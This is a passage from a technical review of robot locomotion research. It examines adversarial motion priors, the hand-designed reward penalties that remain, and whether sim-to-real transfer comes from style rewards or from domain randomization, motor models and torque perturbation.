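Zhu and colleagues suggest that AMP needs as little as one complete gait cycle to imitate a style. Their running policy used a single 1.54-second clip, yet the robot could also turn and climb while running. But the policy began as a copy of the general walking policy, which had already learned to handle obstacles with the larger dataset, so the clip changed the gait of a robot that could already climb.

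When the robot was trained on walking and running together, it took long, fast walking strides instead of running. The paper attributes this to the small amount of running data and the lack of clips between 1 and 2 m/s. AMP's mixed dataset filled that gap with jogging clips, and the gait changes emerged without further help.

A few seconds of motion can therefore be enough when the task stays near the recorded speed and terrain, as with the zombie walk, or when the robot already has the skill and only needs a new gait. Recording more of the same motion doesn't widen the range; nearly four minutes of walking never produced a run. For stairs, high platforms or a wide range of speeds, it is safer to record those movements and the transitions between them, and to give the discriminator enough context to match each movement to its situation.

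## Which hand-designed terms remain and what makes policies transfer

According to Premise 4, policies work on real robots because they stay close to the reference motion. If that were right, an engineer with good motion clips and a style reward could remove the penalties and still deploy the policy. The reward lists that researchers publish with their hardware results show how far they have gone toward removing those penalties.

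### Six reward lists

Four of the six lists compared here come from work already described: Zhu and colleagues' hiking G1, the Kuavo humanoid in *T-GMP*, Peri and colleagues' Go2, and the video-imitating G1 in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories*, which uses tracking rewards instead of a style reward. The other two come from projects that also use AMP. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the Booster T1 humanoid to walk and run. In *Learning to Walk in Costume*, Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) trained Cosmo, an entertainment robot that looks like a film character.

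The counts below exclude the style reward, rewards for following a command or a reference, and bonuses for staying upright. By this count, the hand-designed baseline for the A1 had 13 terms. The grouping of terms by kind is approximate.

| Work and robot | Terms | Smoothness and effort | Feet and contact | Joint and motor limits | Posture and falls | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
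| Flores Alvarez and colleagues, Cosmo | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Protect the outer shells |
| Peri and colleagues, Go2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Save energy (torque term) |
| *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories*, G1 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Narrow the reality gap, step safely |
| *T-GMP*, Kuavo | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Smooth motion, low energy use, firm footholds |
| Chen and colleagues, T1 | 16 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | Regularization |
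| Zhu and colleagues, G1 | 20 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Physical safety |

Every team kept at least one term for smoothness or effort and at least one for feet or contact. Many of these terms depend on torque, changes in action, contact force or the shape of the ground, and AMP's original discriminator receives none of these inputs. By contrast, a discriminator can evaluate posture directly. Cosmo's reward has no posture term, and T-GMP's has only a penalty for ending an episode early, although its experts trained with posture constraints.

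The video-imitation paper gives a reason for nearly every term. It penalizes changes in action because "slower behavior reduces sim-to-real gap". It penalizes slipping feet and joints past their limits because of inaccuracies in the simulator, and adds four terms for the feet to make steps safer and prevent hardware damage.

Some penalties may remain only because they came with the training code. T-GMP and Chen and colleagues both give joint acceleration a weight of −2.5 × 10⁻⁷, exactly the weight in the A1 baseline, although Kuavo weighs more than four times as much as an A1. Chen and colleagues also use the baseline's weights for rolling and pitching (−0.05) and for unwanted contacts (−1), as do Zhu and colleagues. The teams probably inherited these numbers, so someone would have to remove each term to find out whether the robot needs it.

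### A robot in costume

Flores Alvarez and colleagues removed some hand-designed reward terms. The robot Cosmo weighs 25 kg, including 4 kg in its oversized head, and its decorative shells restrict its movement. In simulation, the same joint motions shifted Cosmo's centre of mass by 30 mm, compared with 6 mm for ARTEMIS, a conventional humanoid.

The reference motion came from three sources: a standing pose, human motion capture of a swaggering walk, and recordings of Cosmo walking under a conventional model-based controller. The researchers say the human clips were not enough for safe deployment because they covered only fixed speeds and contained no information about the robot's dynamics. The retargeting also ignored the robot's shells, so the foot covers pass through each other in some clips. The reward included the style reward, two terms for following commands, one for smooth joint targets,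 and three for the feet (stumbling, orientation and height).

Without the height term or the stumble term, Cosmo took faster steps with dangerous spikes in impact force. With all the terms, a step took about 0.24 seconds and the force built up more gently. The style reward stayed on throughout, but there was little reason to expect it to prevent the spikes, because the clips contain no contact forces and a human performer has no shells to protect.

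The researchers also removed parts of the reference motion. Without the controller's recordings, the policy stepped rapidly and ineffectively, barely lifting its feet, and could not speed up smoothly from a standstill. Without the standing pose, it almost jumped when it began to walk. The foot terms could not make up for the missing recordings, nor had the style reward made up for missing foot terms. The recordings that prevented the rapid stepping were of the robot's own motion, which supports a narrower version of premise 1, that motion is a safer guide when the same machine has already performed it.

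The study also varied the style weight, using five training seeds per setting. Task and safety scores have a maximum of 1, and style match scores closer to zero are better.

| Style weight | Task | Safety | Style match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.754 | 0.720 | −0.420 |
| 0.5 | 0.749 | 0.715 | −0.412 |
| 0.7 | 0.738 | 0.696 | −0.372 |
| 0.9 | 0.742 | 0.679 | −0.378 |

Flores Alvarez and colleagues see a trade-off between style and safety. The safety score falls at each step, by 0.041 in total, but each score has a spread of about 0.11. If that spread is the standard deviation between seeds, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so the drop could easily be chance. The style-match score comes from a single fixed discriminator, and Mu and colleagues' experiments with frozen discriminators give reason to distrust such scores. The claim that Cosmo balances best with a 3.2 kg head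 is also uncertain, because the average scores for five head masses ranged only from 0.61 to 0.68, with spreads of about 0.1.

Halving the weight on the safety terms had a larger effect, lowering the safety score from about 0.70 to 0.57, a drop of roughly twice the standard error. Part of this drop is automatic, because the score consists of the same terms whose weight changed. Still, the policy was sensitive to hand-set weights even with a style reward, which counts slightly against the claim that style rewards reduce tuning. A proper test would repeat the sweep without the style reward.

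On hardware, Cosmo recovered its balance within two seconds of a disturbance and walked on flat ground with joint torques inside a safe range of 20 newton-metres. The researchers credit the transfer partly to domain randomization, which covered friction, mass, motor gains, delay and pushes. They did not test the robot with a policy trained without randomization or with one trained without AMP.

### A foot on the edge of a step

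The penalty for stepping on edges gives stronger evidence, because Zhu and colleagues tested policies trained with and without it on a real G1, keeping the style reward in both cases. Besides the stairs described earlier, they tested a deep gap, which the simulated robot crossed in 100% of trials with the penalty and 99.94% without it. The real robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with the penalty and 3 of 10 without it.

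The combined total for the stairs and the gap is 28 successes in 30 trials, against 17 in 30. If the penalty had no effect and the trials were independent, a difference this large would occur about once in 500 experiments. Variation between training runs could still account for some of the difference.

The simulated footsteps explain the failures. Around the gap, an average of 21% of the foot rested on the ground without the penalty, compared with 84% with it. According to Zhu and colleagues, training favours short, low-effort steps that land on the nearest edge, and the simulator's simplified contact physics lets those steps succeed. This is simulator exploitation as defined earlier, because the high score depends on an error in how the simulator models contact. It occurred despite the style reward.

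A larger style weight would probably not have fixed the foot placement. The discriminator scores short sequences of the robot's own states, and the joint angles can be almost the same whether a foot is planted firmly on the step or hanging halfway over the edge.

### The case against crediting the imitation method

Li and colleagues go further in their survey, arguing that the choice of imitation algorithm has no intrinsic connection to transfer. They attribute transfer mainly to domain randomization, regularization, and system identification (measuring the real robot and setting the simulator to match). They also warn that adversarial methods are more sensitive to regularization than tracking methods are, which can make a particular penalty look more effective than it is. The torque penalty that determined whether Peri and colleagues' Go2 could walk might be an example.

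According to the survey, discriminators still require hand-tuning. Someone has to choose their inputs, and the scale of each input acts as a hidden weight. If joint angles vary by about 1 radian and joint velocities by about 10 radians per second, an unscaled discriminator tends to react more strongly to the velocities.

The work of Chen and colleagues shows these other measures in practice. They measured how much torque each of the T1's motors can deliver at different speeds and put the limits into the simulator. They also added the inertia that each motor's rotor presents at the joint,

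$$J_{\text{arm}} = N^2 J_m$$

where $J_m$ is the rotor's own inertia and $N$ the gear ratio. With a ratio of 10, the joint feels a hundred times the rotor's inertia, so leaving it out makes simulated legs too easy to swing. The team randomized friction, mass and motor gains, and checked the policy in two more simulators before using the robot. The real T1 ran at up to 2 m/s and kept its balance when hit by a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m. After replacing the robot-specific parts of the pipeline, the team also got a different humanoid, the K1, to run. But all these measures were in place together with AMP and 16 hand-designed terms. The only component the researchers removed was a set of extra reference clips, and they judged the effect by discriminator scores rather than by transfer.

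The survey includes no experiment of its own to support its position on transfer. It also compares two ways of using reference motion, whereas premise 4 is about whether using it helps at all. The best reply is that a style reward is a regularizer, and regularization is on the survey's list. On the A1, the policy trained with neither a style reward nor penalties was too violent to try on hardware, while the policies trained with either one apparently ran on it.

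There is similar evidence for robots getting up after a fall. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares an AMP-based controller with HoST, an earlier method without reference motion. On flat ground in simulation, their success rates were 100% and 99.7%. HoST's movements were jerky, while with the AMP-based controller the robot folded its legs, pushed up with its arms and had fewer abrupt changes in hip and knee acceleration. The AMP discriminator received only joint positions over five time steps. The methods also differ in other ways, and the paper reports hardware trials only for the AMP-based controller, so the comparison supports smoother motion but not better transfer.

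This reply defends only part of premise 4. If a style reward helps because it regularizes the policy, another regularizer might do the same, as Fu and colleagues' energy penalty did on the A1 without any recorded motion.

Good reference data does not guarantee efficient motion on a different body, or even on the same one. Dog motion from the same source led to lower energy use than a hand-designed reward on the A1, but higher energy use than one on the Husky. On concrete, the Go2 policy drew more current than the factory controller it copied. Li and colleagues also argue that low energy use usually reflects the reference data and not the algorithm, which is too simple an explanation of these results.

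### Perturbing the torques instead

Cha and colleagues tested another explanation for transfer by keeping the reward fixed and changing how they disturbed the simulator. They begin by showing that randomizing a physical parameter is equivalent to adding a torque:

$$\bar M(q)\,\ddot q + \bar h(s) = \tau + \tau_{\text{DR}}(s;\,p)$$

The bars mark the simulator's standard values, $\bar h$ collects gravity, contact and the effects of velocity, $s$ is the state, and $p$ represents the randomized parameters. Making a leg heavier, for example, has the same effect as adding a torque that resists its acceleration and pulls it down. Domain randomization can therefore produce only the torques that the simulator's formulas allow, and no choice of mass or friction will imitate a springy gearbox.

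To produce a wider variety, they generate the extra torque with a small neural network whose weights are random:

$$\tau_\phi(s) = \sigma_{\lim}\tanh\left(\mathrm{MLP}_\phi(s)\right)$$

The network is never trained, and its weights $\phi$ are redrawn each episode, so the policy has to cope with a new, consistent distortion of the physics. The limit $\sigma_{\lim}$ is 50 newton-metres at the joints, and a similar perturbation pushes the body with up to 80 newtons. Half the simulated robots train without perturbations, which the researchers found necessary for learning a proper gait.

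On the TOCABI humanoid, they compared this method with domain randomization and random force injection, which adds random torques that don't depend on the robot's state.

| Test | Domain randomization | Random force injection | Torque perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated speed with springs at the joints (command 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Seeds still walking after 60 s on soft, rough simulated ground with altered feet | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
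| Simulated success with randomization ranges widened by 10% | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Soft gym mat, real robot | All seeds fell | Some seeds crossed | All seeds crossed |

The spring test may favour the new method. The springs have a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, so they apply 50 newton-metres to a joint that is 0.2 radians from its starting angle, which equals the largest torque perturbation used in training. The gym mat test is more convincing because the mat is real and none of the policies had trained on it.

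All three methods worked on the laboratory floor, including its uneven and slippery patches. They differed only when the ground was much softer than in training. A successful walk across a laboratory is therefore a weak test of what caused the transfer, though it is the main hardware evidence in several AMP papers.

This route does not make the reward simpler. Cha and colleagues penalize energy use, oscillation, hard impacts and jerky actions. They also still rely on reference motion for the feet, but they compute it from the command instead of recording it with motion capture. The forward step length is the commanded speed times the step duration, so at 0.5 m/s with 0.8-second steps, the foot should land 0.4 m ahead unless a cap on step length applies. Without this reference, the robot moved jerkily and asymmetrically, especially when walking sideways.

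### Shorter rewards without recordings

Some of the shortest reward lists come from teams that used no reference motion. By the same count as in the table above, Bjelonic and colleagues needed three hand-designed terms with a fitted motor model, and Fu and colleagues needed one. Every team in the table used at least four such terms, even with a style reward or tracking rewards.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because five of the six robots in the table are humanoids, which fall more easily than quadrupeds. But even among quadrupeds, Peri and colleagues' Go2 needed a torque penalty on top of AMP, while Fu and colleagues' A1 walked on hardware with only an energy penalty. Both teams with short rewards focused their effort on other parts of the work, Fu and colleagues on the training set-up and Bjelonic and colleagues on measuring the motors.

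An engineer could also use a language model to write and adjust the penalties. That would mainly support the "less tuning" claim, because the penalties would remain. If the language model evaluated its rewards only by simulated results, the same simulator errors could mislead both it and the policy.

### Changing one thing at a time

A few hardware experiments come close to changing a single factor, though mostly one other than the style reward.

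| What changed | Robot | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Motor model, with the reward fixed (Bjelonic and colleagues) | ANYmal | Lost control within about 3 seconds without it; walked with it |
| Type of perturbation, with the reward fixed (Cha and colleagues) | TOCABI | All seeds fell on the mat with domain randomization; all crossed with torque perturbation |
| Torque penalty, with AMP on (Peri and colleagues) | Go2 | Jumped and failed without it; walked with it |
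| Edge penalty, with AMP on (Zhu and colleagues) | G1 | 17 of 30 trials without it; 28 of 30 with it |
| Style reward (Shen and colleagues) | Humanoid | Lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles on the hardest terrain without it |

The motor model, the perturbations and the two penalties each determined whether a robot walked or failed in at least some conditions. Removing the style reward also made the robot perform worse, but the reported fault was in how it lifted its legs, and Shen and colleagues do not report a comparable count of falls. The evidence so far therefore favours Li and colleagues' explanation of transfer over premise 4, although it comes from different robots and mostly small numbers of trials.

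None of these experiments varied both the reward and the randomization. An experiment that did would train policies for one robot with either a style reward or hand-designed penalties, each with and without domain randomization, using several seeds for each of the four combinations. The trials should include ground unlike anything in training, since TOCABI's policies were hard to tell apart on the laboratory floor. If premise 4 is right, the style-reward policies should keep walking without randomization where the penalty-trained ones fall. If Li and colleagues are right, both kinds should fall without randomization and walk with it.
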